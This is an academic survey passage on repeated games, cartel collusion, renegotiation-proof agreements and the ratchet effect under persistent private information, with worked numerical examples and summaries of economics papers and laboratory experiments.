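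In Athey and Bagwell (2004), *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks*, firms can speed up repayment with an "odd-even" scheme. The low-cost firm gets most of the market in odd periods and a reduced share in the next even period, whether or not costs are equal. If costs rarely change, this often gives the sale to the higher-cost firm. With two cost levels, firms can reach first-best profits if their patience is high relative to the persistence of costs. If persistence is high relative to patience, the best scheme is a fixed price with stable market shares.

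Skrzypacz and Toikka (2015) show in *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade* that meeting more often need not help parties trade efficiently, even in cases where greater patience would. A plausible explanation is that a firm that meets its partner monthly instead of yearly gives the next meeting more weight, but is also much more likely to have the same cost when it comes. They derive an exact condition for trade to be efficient, voluntary and free of subsidy, which requires the parties' expectations about the future to be similar enough. This limits both how persistent their values can be and how much each can privately know about how its own values will change.

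### When a rule must treat everyone alike

Parties can trade favours only if one can do worse than another in future. This is impossible if firms can see the prices on offer but not who offered them, as when a government agency publishes the winning bid in an auction but not the bidder's name. Firms can then make a claim costly only through a punishment that falls on everyone, such as a price war.

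Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2002), in *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, asked what firms would do under this restriction. Suppose two firms have transitory costs uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and customers will pay at most 1.

| Scheme | Average profit per firm | Share of first-best |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper firm sells at 1 (costs public) | 1/3 | 100% |
| Both firms always charge 1 and split the market | 1/4 | 75% |
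| Cheaper firm always sells (costs private) | at most 1/6 | 50% |

The last row follows from the same steps as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. A firm with a cost of 1 earns nothing, and a firm's chance of selling depends on its cost as it did for the seller in the uniform example, so a firm that reports its cost honestly again gains 1/6 on average. Punishments that hit both firms can only reduce this. Each firm could have earned the same 1/6 by competing normally. With a single rigid price, the firms lose the savings from letting the lower-cost firm sell, but neither has a reason to lie about its cost.

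Athey and colleagues prove that patient firms do best with a rigid price whenever the distribution of costs is log-concave, a condition that the uniform and many other common distributions satisfy. In the uniform example, firms are patient enough if δ is at least 6/7. If they are less patient, a firm with very low costs will be tempted to undercut the others, and the best scheme may let it do so without retaliation. Athey and colleagues compare this to an escape clause, a term that lets a party suspend part of its promise in stated circumstances. The results assume that customers buy the same amount at any price up to their limit. When demand falls as prices rise, the best scheme may include price wars.

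The evidence from cartels broadly fits. A European cartonboard cartel with about twenty members kept market shares stable and changed its common price every six months. Where Athey and colleagues found firms trading market share over time, the cartels were usually small and well organised. These are collected examples rather than a systematic test, and Athey and colleagues acknowledge other explanations for rigid prices, such as the cost of changing them.

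### Patience as a reason to hold out

In the results above, more patience either helps or makes no difference. Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that patience can also do harm, because parties have to choose a deal before they can enforce one.

In his model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Under a deal z, state 1 receives z a year and state 2 receives 1 − z. One deal, x, is better for state 1 and the other, y, is better for state 2. Until they agree, the states lose c₁ and c₂ a year from not cooperating. Each holds out until one gives in, and the deal they settle on then becomes a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A state that cheats earns a per year until the other notices, which takes a time Δ, and cooperation then ends for good. If r is the rate at which the states discount the future, so that a low r means patience,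 state 1 will keep to the deal when

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c₁)/(a − z)]

and a matching condition applies to state 2. Patience and quick detection both make a deal easier to enforce. If the states have equal costs of not cooperating, an even split is also easier to enforce than a lopsided one, because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat.

Patience has the opposite effect on the bargaining. Getting the better deal is worth (x − y)/r, which grows as r falls, while waiting another year costs relatively less. In any equilibrium with some delay, if neither state gives in at once, the average time to agreement is

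(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

For x = 1, y = 0 and costs of 5 each, this is one year when r is 10%, two years when r is 5% and ten years when r is 1%.

Patience lengthens the standoff but does not change the expected share of the total gain lost to delay, which is (x − y)/(1 + c₁ + c₂) whatever the value of r, or about 9% in this example. The states lose a year of cooperation at r = 10% and ten years at 1%, but at the lower rate each year makes up a smaller share of the total gain.

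Fearon also gave each state private information about its own cost of not cooperating, drawn uniformly between 1 and 2. States with low costs hold out longer, so delay shows that a state's position is strong. He puts the average delay at about 1/r, but that appears to be when the more stubborn state would have given in. The talks end when the other state gives in, which under his formulas takes about 0.31/r on average. The delay still grows without limit as r falls, and the share of the gain lost is again constant, at about 21%.

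The most important assumption is that only two deals are possible. Fearon acknowledges that states can usually propose compromises, and that when information is public and they can make any offer, models typically predict immediate agreement at every r. With private information, whether agreement is delayed depends on the model. Economists have shown that delay disappears as the parties become more patient if one side makes all the offers, only the other side has private information, and both know that a deal is worthwhile. In other models, delay can still grow without limit, because a party with a strong position has to wait longer to prove it when the parties are more patient.

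Even if only two deals are available, the states could toss a coin to choose between them. In Fearon's example with private costs, a state with the lowest possible cost always wins the standoff but has to wait, and its expected gain over not cooperating is about 1.23/r. A coin toss at the start would give it 1.5/r, and every other type would also prefer the toss. The states could also alternate between the deals, trading the choice of terms as they trade other favours. Both solutions work only if the state that loses the toss, or whose turn is over, does not go back to holding out.

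Fearon also assumes that the chosen deal lasts indefinitely. He finds that states settle faster when the gains from cooperation will last for only a limited time, because there is less to win by waiting. Shorter agreements might therefore reduce delay, but the states would have to negotiate more often. When more than two states negotiate, the others may go ahead without a state that holds out. Fearon cites the talks on the Single European Act, in which France and Germany could credibly threaten to form a free trade area without Britain.

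Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections in the 1950s, and American officials argued that they could not enforce arms limits without them. But in a 1955 memo, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out for better terms. Once satellites made monitoring possible, the main disputes in the SALT I talks were about which missiles to count and at what levels. Matthew Evangelista, whose research Fearon draws on, concluded instead that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could conceivably reach. If so, there may have been no mutually acceptable deal for hard bargaining to delay.

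The wider evidence is weaker than it looks. Many studies of negotiations find that governments worry more about terms than about cheating, but governments that expect cheating may never start serious talks, so they would not appear in these studies. Fearon could not measure how patient governments were, so he used how long they expected an agreement to last as a proxy. He notes that disputes over territory, such as the one between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands, can go on for decades, while governments quickly agree on short-lived measures such as joint intervention in currency markets. But territory may also be harder to divide than a currency operation, which would produce the same pattern even if patience had no effect.

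## Agreements that survive renegotiation

In Fearon's model, states hold out before they reach a deal. Parties can also renegotiate a deal after one of them cheats, which weakens the threat that kept it in place. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the victim would rather forgive the cheating than stop cooperating forever. A party that expects forgiveness gains 1 by cheating, loses nothing, and can cheat again next period.

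Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argued that if the parties can negotiate a good equilibrium at the start, as economists usually assume, they can do so again after someone cheats.

### One period of penance

An agreement can survive renegotiation if the victim of cheating would rather carry out the punishment than cancel it. Suppose that a player who cheats must cooperate for one period while the victim does not. The cheat gets −1 and the victim gets 3, and then both cooperate again. If the cheat refuses, it faces the same punishment in the next period.

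A party that cheats gets 3 now and −1 next period, instead of 2 in both. It gains 1 and then loses 3, so it will not cheat if 3δ ≥ 1, which means the discount factor δ must be at least 1/3. The cheat must also be willing to do the penance. Accepting gives it −1 now and 2 in every later period, for a total value of −1 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Refusing gives it 0 now and delays those same payoffs by one period. Accepting is therefore at least as good as refusing if the total is at least 0, which again requires δ ≥ 1/3. The victim gets 3 from the penance and would get 2 without it, so it will not agree to cancel.

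Permanent breakdown also needed a δ of 1/3, so the possibility of renegotiation does not make cooperation harder to sustain in this game. Farrell and Maskin credit Eric van Damme with this observation and call it untypical. A party can always secure 0 by never cooperating, so no punishment can leave it with less than 0 overall. In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in most other games, the penance can reduce the cheat's overall payoff to 0 while the victim earns more than it does from cooperation.

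### Weak and strong versions

Farrell and Maskin call a perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if, among the situations it can lead to, none is strictly better for both parties than another. Permanent breakdown fails this test because both parties would rather restart the agreement. The penance passes because the victim prefers it to ordinary cooperation, while the cheat prefers ordinary cooperation.

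The weak test compares the parts of an agreement only with each other. Cheating in every period passes because the plan contains nothing better to return to. An agreement is strongly renegotiation-proof if it is weakly renegotiation-proof and at no point would both parties strictly prefer another weakly renegotiation-proof agreement. Constant cheating fails the strong test when the parties are patient, because they could switch to cooperation backed by penance.

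The two tests give different answers for firms that collude. Farrell and Maskin considered two firms with no costs that could earn a joint profit of 1 by acting as a monopoly. If both firms are patient and cannot renegotiate, they can divide this profit in any way that gives each a positive share. The table shows the smallest share a firm can have when the two can renegotiate.

| How the firms compete | Weak version | Strong version |
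|---|---|---|
| Each chooses how much to produce | Just over 1/9 | Just over 1/4 |
| Each chooses a price, and the cheaper firm gets all the customers | About 0.32 | No such agreement exists |

Firms that choose quantities can punish a cheat by making it produce nothing while the other firm sells. The cheat must not be too tempted to resume production, so its normal share cannot be tiny. When firms choose prices instead, it is harder to hurt the cheat and reward the victim, because the cheat could slightly undercut any price the victim charges and earn about as much as the victim would have earned. The victim can prevent this only by choosing its price at random, which wastes some of the profit. If the firms are patient enough, every weakly renegotiation-proof agreement reaches a point where both would prefer a different one.

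Farrell and Maskin concede that the strong test may be too strict. It rejects an agreement whenever the parties would prefer an alternative that passes the weak test, but they may also abandon that alternative. In *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently developed the same weak concept, which they called internal consistency, and dealt with this problem differently. In their version, one set of plans can dominate another either directly or through a chain of intermediate sets. A set is consistent if it dominates every set that dominates it, and at least one such set always exists. The parties are supposed to resist a tempting alternative because they can see that it would lead them to a point where they would want to come back. Farrell and Maskin doubt that this reasoning would persuade anyone if the alternative were also consistent. In the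 prisoner's dilemma, Bernheim and Ray found that for some intermediate levels of patience only cyclical behaviour is consistent.

Other definitions, by Peter DeMarzo and by Geir Asheim, give the original agreement more authority by letting either party insist on going back to it at any time. Asheim noticed that this can make the parties afraid to cancel a punishment. One of them could pretend to accept the new terms, cheat, and then demand a return to the old ones, under which the cheater would escape punishment because both had departed from the plan. It is hard to tell which definition fits two parties without knowing how much weight they give their original agreement.

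Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof of their general conditions for the weak version and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The penance example does not depend on that proof, since one can check each step directly. Farrell and Maskin doubted that their definitions suit three or more parties, because some parties could renegotiate without the others.

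### When honest conduct looks like cheating

In the examples so far, nobody carries out a punishment, so it does not matter how wasteful one would be. Private information changes this. Suppose that A supplies parts to B, and the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma are now averages. B sees only whether the parts arrive on time. If A makes a full effort, they are late 10% of the time because of breakdowns at the factory that only A can see. If A cheats by cutting corners, they are late 60% of the time. A can see everything that B does.

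If B ignores late deliveries, A will cut corners, so A has to be punished for a late delivery even when it has done nothing wrong. But B can work out that A has done nothing wrong, because the agreement gives A good reason to make an effort. Both parties would then know they were punishing bad luck, which makes them more likely to cancel the punishment. If A expects them to cancel it, A no longer has that reason to make an effort.

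The table compares four responses to a late delivery for δ = 0.9. Each would deter A from cutting corners if the parties carried it out. Without any punishments, the relationship would be worth 20 to each party.

| Response to a late delivery | Worth to A | Worth to B | Share of possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop cooperating for ever | 10.5 | 10.5 | 52.6% |
| Both stop cooperating for two periods | 17.1 | 17.1 | 85.4% |
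| A does one period of penance | 17.3 | 20.9 | 95.5% |
| A pays B a fine of 2.22 and both keep cooperating | 18.0 | 22.0 | 100% |

Both parties would want to cancel the first two punishments, but B would insist on the third and fourth because it gains from them. Noise also requires the parties to be more patient. A late delivery is only 50 percentage points more likely when A cheats, so the penance deters half as well as before, and δ must be at least 2/3 instead of 1/3.

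The calculation assumes that both parties can see when the parts arrive. If only B can see this, B has a reason to complain about every delivery, because each complaint earns it a penance or a fine. B will report honestly only if it gains nothing from complaining, so whatever A loses has to go to waste or to an outsider. But then B has no reason to insist on the punishment, and A could avoid it by offering B a small payment. An agreement that removes the incentive for false complaints may therefore be vulnerable to renegotiation. If types are persistent, the parties may also want to change the terms because of what past conduct has revealed.

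### Paying instead of punishing

Fines alone cannot sustain cooperation, even though they move value from one party to the other without destroying any. Suppose that the parties in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperate, whatever has happened, and punish only by demanding money. A party could then cheat in every period, refuse to pay, and get 3 each time. To deter both parties from cheating, the agreement would have to be worth at least 3 a period to each of them, but cooperation produces only 4 in total. Refusing to pay must therefore lead to a worse outcome for the party that refuses, and at least some of the time that outcome will be wasteful.

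*Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments* (Baliga and Evans 2000) makes this argument in general and shows how little waste is necessary. In its agreement, a cheat is punished for one period, in which it pays a fine and both parties act in ways that are bad for it. They then cooperate again, but the cheat gives up nearly all of its share of the gains from then on. This lasting loss of income still matters to very patient parties. A single fine would not deter them, because each party has limited money per period and one period's payment matters less as δ approaches 1.

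Strongly renegotiation-proof agreements exist whenever the parties are patient and have enough money to pay each other, even in games such as price competition where none exists without payments. As the discount factor δ approaches 1, all such agreements become approximately efficient. Coase's claim that bargaining leads to efficient outcomes therefore holds in a weaker form without a court. Renegotiation-proofness does not determine how the parties divide the gains, because patient parties can sustain any efficient division that gives each of them more than it could secure alone.

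The proof's requirement of "enough money" is demanding. In every period, each party must have more than three times the largest payoff in the game, which would be more than 9 in the prisoner's dilemma. The proof also assumes that each party sees what the other does. Baliga and Evans acknowledge that if these observations were slightly noisy, the parties might prefer a somewhat inefficient agreement that never required punishment, because the agreement in the proof punishes cheating very harshly.

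Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) applied similar reasoning to an employer and a worker whose effort or costs may be private. If the employer can reward or penalise the worker with money at the end of each period, they do not need to create incentives by changing the future terms of the job. After a breach they can therefore return to the same efficient terms with a different division of the gains. But neither will pay more than the relationship is worth to it, which limits how strong the incentives can be. When the limit binds and the worker's costs are private, the best contract requires the same effort from workers with different costs, at least among those with low costs, and so gives up some of the gains. Susanne Goldlücke and Sebastian Kranz (2013) later worked out which divisions survive renegotiation at any given discount factor when the parties can pay each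 other.

### What the parties do while they disagree

Once the parties can pay each other, the penance is vulnerable to renegotiation. It produces a total payoff of 2 in the period when the cheat carries it out, while cooperation would produce 4. The cheat would pay up to 3 to cooperate instead, and the victim would accept anything over 1. They will probably strike a deal, and its terms become the actual punishment.

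In *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, Miller and Watson model renegotiation as bargaining at the start of every period, when the parties can also make immediate payments. If the parties fail to agree, they make no payments and follow a plan for disagreement, which may be wasteful. If they agree, they achieve the highest joint payoff they can and share the gain over disagreement according to their bargaining power. Miller and Watson object that earlier work requires the parties to behave the same way whether or not they have agreed. Strikes and lockouts suggest that people often behave worse when they fail to agree.

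With equal bargaining power, the cheat and the victim split the 2 that they gain by cancelling the penance. The cheat ends up with 0 instead of −1 and the victim with 4 instead of 3, so the cheat in effect pays a fine of 2. It gains 1 by cheating and loses 2 a period later, which deters it only if δ is at least 1/2. The parties need to be more patient than they would need to be if they could not pay each other, because the settlement reduces the punishment for cheating.

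If the cheat has all the bargaining power, it only has to compensate the victim for the lost penance, and its fine falls to 1. A fine of 1 can never deter cheating if the parties normally share the gains equally. The agreement then has to give the stronger party more than half of the gains, so that it has more to lose. Miller and Watson show that in other games the allocation of bargaining power can greatly change the total gains as well as their division. They also prove that an equilibrium of their kind exists at every discount factor, whereas Baliga and Evans could guarantee existence only for patient parties.

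In their model the parties always reach agreement in the end, so the wasteful plan remains only a threat. They expect that explaining why real disputes sometimes continue would require private information or excessive optimism, but they do not address that question.

Miller and Watson let the parties choose in advance what happens if talks fail. Often the fallback is the last deal. Pei's *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) models two parties who divide a fixed amount in every period. Each can stay flexible or incur a small cost to commit to a demand. If their demands are incompatible, they lose that period's gains. If both stay flexible, they repeat their last successful division. Each party values additional gains less the more it has, so an equal split produces the highest total value.

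If the fallback did not depend on what the parties did, neither would commit to a moderate demand. When each period's split becomes the next period's fallback, Pei finds equilibria in which patient parties commit to half in almost every period. A party that stays flexible risks getting nothing in this period and having nothing as its fallback in the next. A party that demands everything usually meets a rival that has committed to half, and both get nothing. If each party's utility is the square root of its share, commitment costs 0.01 and δ is 0.99, Pei's equations imply that each party commits to half in 97.6% of periods and stays flexible in most of the others. It demands everything about once in 7,000 periods. Each party's average payoff is about 0.697 a period, compared with 0.707 from an equal split with no commitment cost.

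These agreements nearly survive renegotiation, because at every possible fallback the parties waste so little that they would gain almost nothing by reopening the deal. The result holds only in the limit, as patience rises and the cost of commitment falls. Pei also leaves out private information, so it is unclear whether a party that cannot tell a bluff from a real need would defend an equal split as reliably.

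### What people do in the laboratory

In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) designed a game in which renegotiation should make cooperation impossible. Two subjects play firms that choose a low, medium or high price in each of two periods. In the first period, both do well at the high price, but each can gain by undercutting the other with the medium price. In the second period, the payoffs let the firms settle on any of the three prices, and both prefer the high one.

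| What happens | Period 1 payoff | Period 2 payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the high price throughout | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| A firm undercuts, then both charge the low price | 114 | 30 | 144 |
| A firm undercuts, then both charge the high price | 114 | 120 | 234 |

A threat to charge the low price in the second period makes undercutting unprofitable. But carrying it out would reduce the victim's payoff by 90 too, and the game has no equivalent of the penance, under which the victim gains. If the subjects can talk between the periods, they should agree on the high price whatever happened in the first period. Knowing this, they should undercut each other in the first period.

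Subjects played the game repeatedly, with a randomly chosen partner each time. When they could not communicate, collusion in the first period soon collapsed. Letting them choose from a short list of messages before the game helped only briefly, even when the list included threats, because the threatened punishments were too mild to deter cheating. Open chat before the game worked better. Collusion rose, declined for a while, and then returned to its initial high level. A subject who sent a credible threat was 40 percent less likely to cheat, and one who received such a threat was 26 percent less likely. Promises made the sender 19 percent less likely to cheat but had no such effect on the receiver.

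When subjects could also chat between the two periods, collusion was more common than in any other version and never declined, which is the opposite of the prediction. As the theory predicted, people tried to avoid carrying out punishments, and the financial punishments for cheating were the weakest of any version with communication. But the victims used the second chat to scold the cheats, often and enthusiastically. Cooper and Kühn think this form of punishment explains the result. It costs the victim nothing and may even be enjoyable, so the victim has no reason to cancel it. It might be less effective between large organisations, where the person who hears the complaint may not have made the decision.

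Experiments with noisy information also find more cooperation than theory suggests. In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009), subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and saw only an imperfect public signal of the players' actions. Payoffs fell as the signal became noisier, but they were below the theoretical maximum when there was little noise and above it when there was a lot. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared accurate information with noisy public signals and noisy private signals. Subjects sustained cooperation in all three cases. Under noise they used more complicated strategies and were more lenient, which reduced the damage from punishing partners who had cooperated.

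## Persistent private information and the cost of revealing it

A party whose type is persistent has a further reason to conceal it. If it reveals its costs or alternatives today, the other party will know how much it can ask for tomorrow. Economists use the term "ratchet effect" for both the resulting loss and the concealment it causes. The term comes from Soviet planning. A manager who beat his production target could expect a higher target the next year, so he had a reason not to beat it by much.

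### A buyer with something to hide

Suppose a seller can provide a service to a buyer in each of two periods at no cost to herself. The service is worth either 3 or 1 per period to the buyer, and its value is the same in both periods. The buyer knows which, but the seller thinks the two values are equally likely. The discount factor is 0.9. The seller sets a price at the start of each period and cannot commit in the first period to the second-period price.

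In the second period the buyer accepts any price up to his value, because there is no later period. If the seller still thinks the two values are equally likely, she charges 3, which earns 1.5 on average, while charging 1 would earn 1. She would charge 1 only if she thought the chance of a high value was below one in three. If she knows his value, she charges exactly that.

In the first period, a high-value buyer who accepts a price that a low-value buyer would refuse gives himself away and pays 3 next time. If he refuses, the seller takes him for a low-value buyer and charges 1. That leaves him a gain of 2 in the second period, which is worth 1.8 today. He therefore accepts only if the price leaves him at least 1.8 now, so it can be no higher than 1.2. The seller has two serious options:

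- She can charge 1.2. Only a high-value buyer accepts, so his choice reveals his type, which economists call separating. She then charges him 3, or charges 1 to a buyer who refused. Her expected revenue is ½(1.2 + 0.9 × 3) + ½(0.9 × 1) = 2.40.
- She can charge 1. Both types accept and she learns nothing, which economists call pooling. She then charges 3. Her expected revenue is 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35.

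A low-value buyer goes without the service in the first period if the seller charges 1.2, and in the second if she charges 1. Either way, the parties lose a gain of 1 half the time, an expected loss of 0.5 in that period. Prices above 1.2 do worse because a high-value buyer would refuse them at least half the time. The best of these higher prices earns her 2.10.

The table compares these options with two that require commitment. All figures are present values, and each row adds up to 3.80, the most the parties could gain in total.

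| Prices | Seller's revenue | Buyer's expected gain | Gains lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in both periods (needs commitment) | 2.85 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 1.2, then 3 or 1 depending on what the buyer did | 2.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1, then 3 | 2.35 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 1 in both periods (needs commitment) | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0 |

A seller who could commit would charge 3 throughout and never serve a low-value buyer. Her inability to commit lowers her payoff by 0.45, but it also reduces the total waste, because she ends up serving the low-value buyer in one of the periods. The ratchet effect therefore hurts the party that wants the information but need not hurt the pair. Charging 1 in both periods would waste nothing, but the seller would not stick to it, because at the start of the second period she would still think the chance of a high value was one half and would raise the price to 3.

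The longer the future, the more it costs the seller to get a high-value buyer to reveal his value. Suppose the second period lasts twice as long, so its weight is 1.8 instead of 0.9. Hiding his value is then worth 3.6 to a high-value buyer, and the seller would have to pay him 0.6 to use the service in the first period. But a low-value buyer would also take that payment and then turn down the price of 3, so the seller could not learn a buyer's value from his accepting it. If the relationship lasted forever with a discount factor of 0.9, a high-value buyer who passed for a low-value one would gain 2 in every later period, worth 18 today. Patience therefore makes it harder for the seller to learn the buyer's value, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it makes promises easier to keep.

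Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, found the same problem in a two-period model in which a principal adjusts the incentive scheme after seeing how well an agent did. Only the agent knows his ability, which can fall anywhere in a range. No first-period scheme leads agents of every ability to reveal it, and there is much pooling.

### When the parties can rewrite a contract

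If a court enforced long-term contracts, the seller could apparently solve her problem by offering both periods of service for 5.7, their full value to a high-value buyer, and announcing that she will never deal with anyone who declines. A high-value buyer who believed her would sign, and she would earn 2.85.

Once a buyer has declined, however, the seller knows that his value is low, and both would gain from a sale at 1 in the second period. The court will not stop them, since it enforces a contract only when one of the parties asks. A high-value buyer foresees this and signs only if the contract leaves him the 1.8 he could get by declining. The price falls to 3.9 and the seller's revenue to 2.40, the same as without a contract. Her threat to forgo a worthwhile sale gave the buyer a reason to be honest, and renegotiation weakens that reason by letting the sale go ahead.

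Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, compared a series of short-term contracts with a long-term contract that the parties can renegotiate. They found that the renegotiated contract closely resembles the sale of a durable good by a monopolist who keeps cutting the price for those who have not yet bought. The seller generally earns most if she can commit, less if the parties can renegotiate, and least if she can offer only short-term contracts. In the two-period example, she earns the same with renegotiation as with short-term contracts.

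A long-term contract stops a buyer from taking a payment and leaving, but the seller may still prefer to learn nothing in the first period. When the second period has a weight of 1.8, she can separate the types by charging 4.8 for both periods, which earns her 3.30, but she would earn 3.70 by charging 1 now and 3 later. Laffont and Tirole found the same pattern in procurement, where some pooling at the start is desirable if the second period is long enough relative to the first and the parties can renegotiate. They later worked out the full equilibrium of a two-period model of this kind in *Adverse Selection and Renegotiation in Procurement* (1990).

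Dewatripont's *Renegotiation and Information Revelation Over Time* (1989) studies labour contracts in which only the firm knows its profitability. Dewatripont and Maskin's *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (1990) explains the logic with a firm that buys insurance against bad times. The insurer can see the firm's employment but not its profitability, so a prosperous firm is tempted to claim hardship. Under full commitment, the best contract pays out only to firms that employ fewer people than would be efficient. This restriction costs a prosperous firm more than a struggling one, which deters false claims. But employment in the first year reveals which firms are struggling, and the insurer and a struggling firm would then both gain from lifting the restriction in the second year. A prosperous firm that expects them to lift it has less to lose by claiming hardship.

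Dewatripont and Maskin show that the parties may do better by revealing the information gradually. Some prosperous firms imitate struggling ones in the first year, so the insurer cannot tell which of the firms claiming hardship are really struggling. Suppose prosperous and struggling firms are equally common and the wage is 1. At the restricted level of employment, one more worker would produce 1.2 in a struggling firm and 1.8 in a prosperous one. The insurer could gain 0.2 per struggling firm by allowing each one more worker. But claiming hardship would then be worth 0.6 more to a prosperous firm, and the insurer would have to pay each imitator that much to stop it from claiming again in the second year. If at least a third of the prosperous firms are imitating, the insurer's uncertainty therefore keeps the restriction in place.

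Some arrangements that look bad are therefore useful. If the two years are alike and the firm cannot adjust its employment after the first, the parties have nothing to renegotiate and can achieve the full-commitment outcome. They may also choose not to monitor the first year's employment, so that the insurer does not learn something that would lead them both to renegotiate. Private information can also help keep a threat credible. Dewatripont earlier studied a firm that promises its workers high severance pay so that potential competitors expect it to keep up its output. Once a competitor has entered, the firm and its workers would both like to cancel the promise, and under full information they would do so immediately. Private information between them slows the cancellation, so the promise may still deter entry.

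Salanie and Rey (1990), in *Long-term, Short-term and Renegotiation*, proved that short-term contracts the parties can renegotiate do as well as long-term ones when neither side has relevant private information at the time of contracting, their interests conflict, and transfers are not too limited. Salanie and Rey (1996), in *On the Value of Commitment with Asymmetric Information*, found that renegotiable short-term contracts can match a long-term renegotiation-proof contract even with private information. The parties lack a way to commit to not reopening the terms, and a longer contract does not give them one.

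The loss also depends on types being permanent. In *Optimality and Renegotiation in Dynamic Contracting*, Battaglini found that when the agent's type can change, the best contract may be renegotiation-proof, even if the type is highly persistent. In his model, some separation is always worthwhile, and pooling stays the same or increases as types become more persistent.

### Relationships without a court

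*Repeated Bargaining with Persistent Private Information* (Kennan 2001) studies a buyer and a seller who negotiate one contract after another. The gain from each contract is either large or small, only the buyer knows which, and it tends to stay the same from one contract to the next. Kennan's main application is to a union that sells labour to an employer. If the employer accepts an aggressive demand, the union learns that the gain is large and makes another aggressive demand next time. If the employer refuses, the union becomes pessimistic about the gain and makes soft offers that the employer is sure to accept. After several soft offers, the union is optimistic enough to make an aggressive demand again.

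The cycle arises because information goes out of date. Suppose the gain stays the same from one contract to the next 90% of the time. After a refusal, the union puts the chance of a large gain at 10% for the next contract, and then at 18%, 24%, 30% and 34%. If the gains are 3 and 1 as before, and both parties think only about the current contract, the union will make four soft offers and then demand 3. In Kennan's model the parties look further ahead. An employer with a small gain could refuse a soft offer to convince the union that his gain is still small, and restart the run of soft offers. Restarting is worth more to him as the next aggressive demand approaches, so the union has to keep lowering its soft price.

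Sometimes only one party knows how much the relationship is worth to it. In *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (Halac 2012), a firm promises bonuses that no court will enforce, and only the firm knows how good its alternatives are. Suppose it would earn 10 a year by keeping its present workers, and either 4 or 9 by closing the factory and reopening elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future of the relationship is worth 54 to a firm with the poor alternative and 9 to a firm with the good one, and neither will pay a bonus larger than that. If the workers trusted every firm that promised 50, a firm with the good alternative would make the promise, get a year of hard work, and leave without paying.

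How the firm wants to mislead depends on who makes the offers. A firm that makes them wants to look committed so that its promises seem credible, but if the workers make them, it wants to look ready to leave so that they ask for less. Similarly, a government facing weak demands for protection may hide this in tariff talks. Halac cites evidence of both incentives. Firms that have made many unwritten promises to their workers tend to choose accounting methods that raise reported income, and firms that face powerful unions tend to make their profits look smaller.

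Halac proves that the firm can never fully reveal its type through the contract it offers or accepts, since any contract that would prove commitment is even more attractive to a firm that means to default. The workers can learn the type for certain only when a firm breaks a promise or refuses an offer. If the firm makes the offers, either both types promise small bonuses, or both promise large ones and the type with the good alternative eventually defaults. The workers must be paid for that risk, so large promises are optimal only when default is unlikely. Each year without a default makes the workers more confident, and effort may rise. If the workers make the offers, the types separate only when the parties discount the future heavily. The firm with the good alternative then refuses the first offer. If the parties were more patient, the other type would refuse too, for the same reason that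 the high-value buyer declined to pay more than 1.2.

These models assume that one side makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. Malcomson (2015), in *Relational Incentive Contracts with Persistent Private Information*, shows that a more equal division of the gains may not be enough to make people willing to reveal their private information. In the model, a worker's productivity is fixed, known only to him, and can take any value in a range. No court can enforce payment for effort, and once the firm knows his productivity, the two always agree on the best terms they can sustain.

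For many types of worker, the firm cannot credibly promise a bonus large enough to induce the efficient level of effort. The best the parties can do is agree on the highest effort the worker will put in, which leaves him exactly as well off as if he took the fixed wage for one period, did nothing and left. A slightly less productive worker who has imitated him can also take the wage and leave, so he gets the same future payoff. A more productive worker who passes himself off as less productive gains in every later period, because the work is easier for him than the firm believes. To make the more productive worker reveal his type without attracting the less productive one, the firm must ask for much more effort at once.

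The extra effort needed to reveal a worker's type depends on the discount factor. If the cost of effort rises with the square of effort and δ is 0.9, Malcomson's condition implies that the more productive of two nearly identical workers would have to work at least three times as hard in the revealing period as the firm would later ask of the other. No credible bonus would be large enough to induce that effort. Full separation would require such a jump between every pair of neighbouring types, which is impossible over a continuous range. This result holds however the parties divide the gains, whereas Laffont and Tirole's ratchet effect relies on the principal taking all of them.

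Full separation can be possible when there are only two types. The result also covers only types for whom efficient effort is unattainable, and that range is narrow when the parties are patient. In Malcomson's example with δ = 0.9, output at the top of the range is only 12.5% higher than at the bottom. Malcomson (2021), in *Grouping Agents with Persistent Types*, shows that with quadratic costs a firm cannot separate workers within the range at all unless δ is as low as 2/3, and even then it can form no more than two groups. He suggests that this is why employers use a few pay grades and why Toyota puts its suppliers into a small number of categories, though administrative convenience could also explain both.

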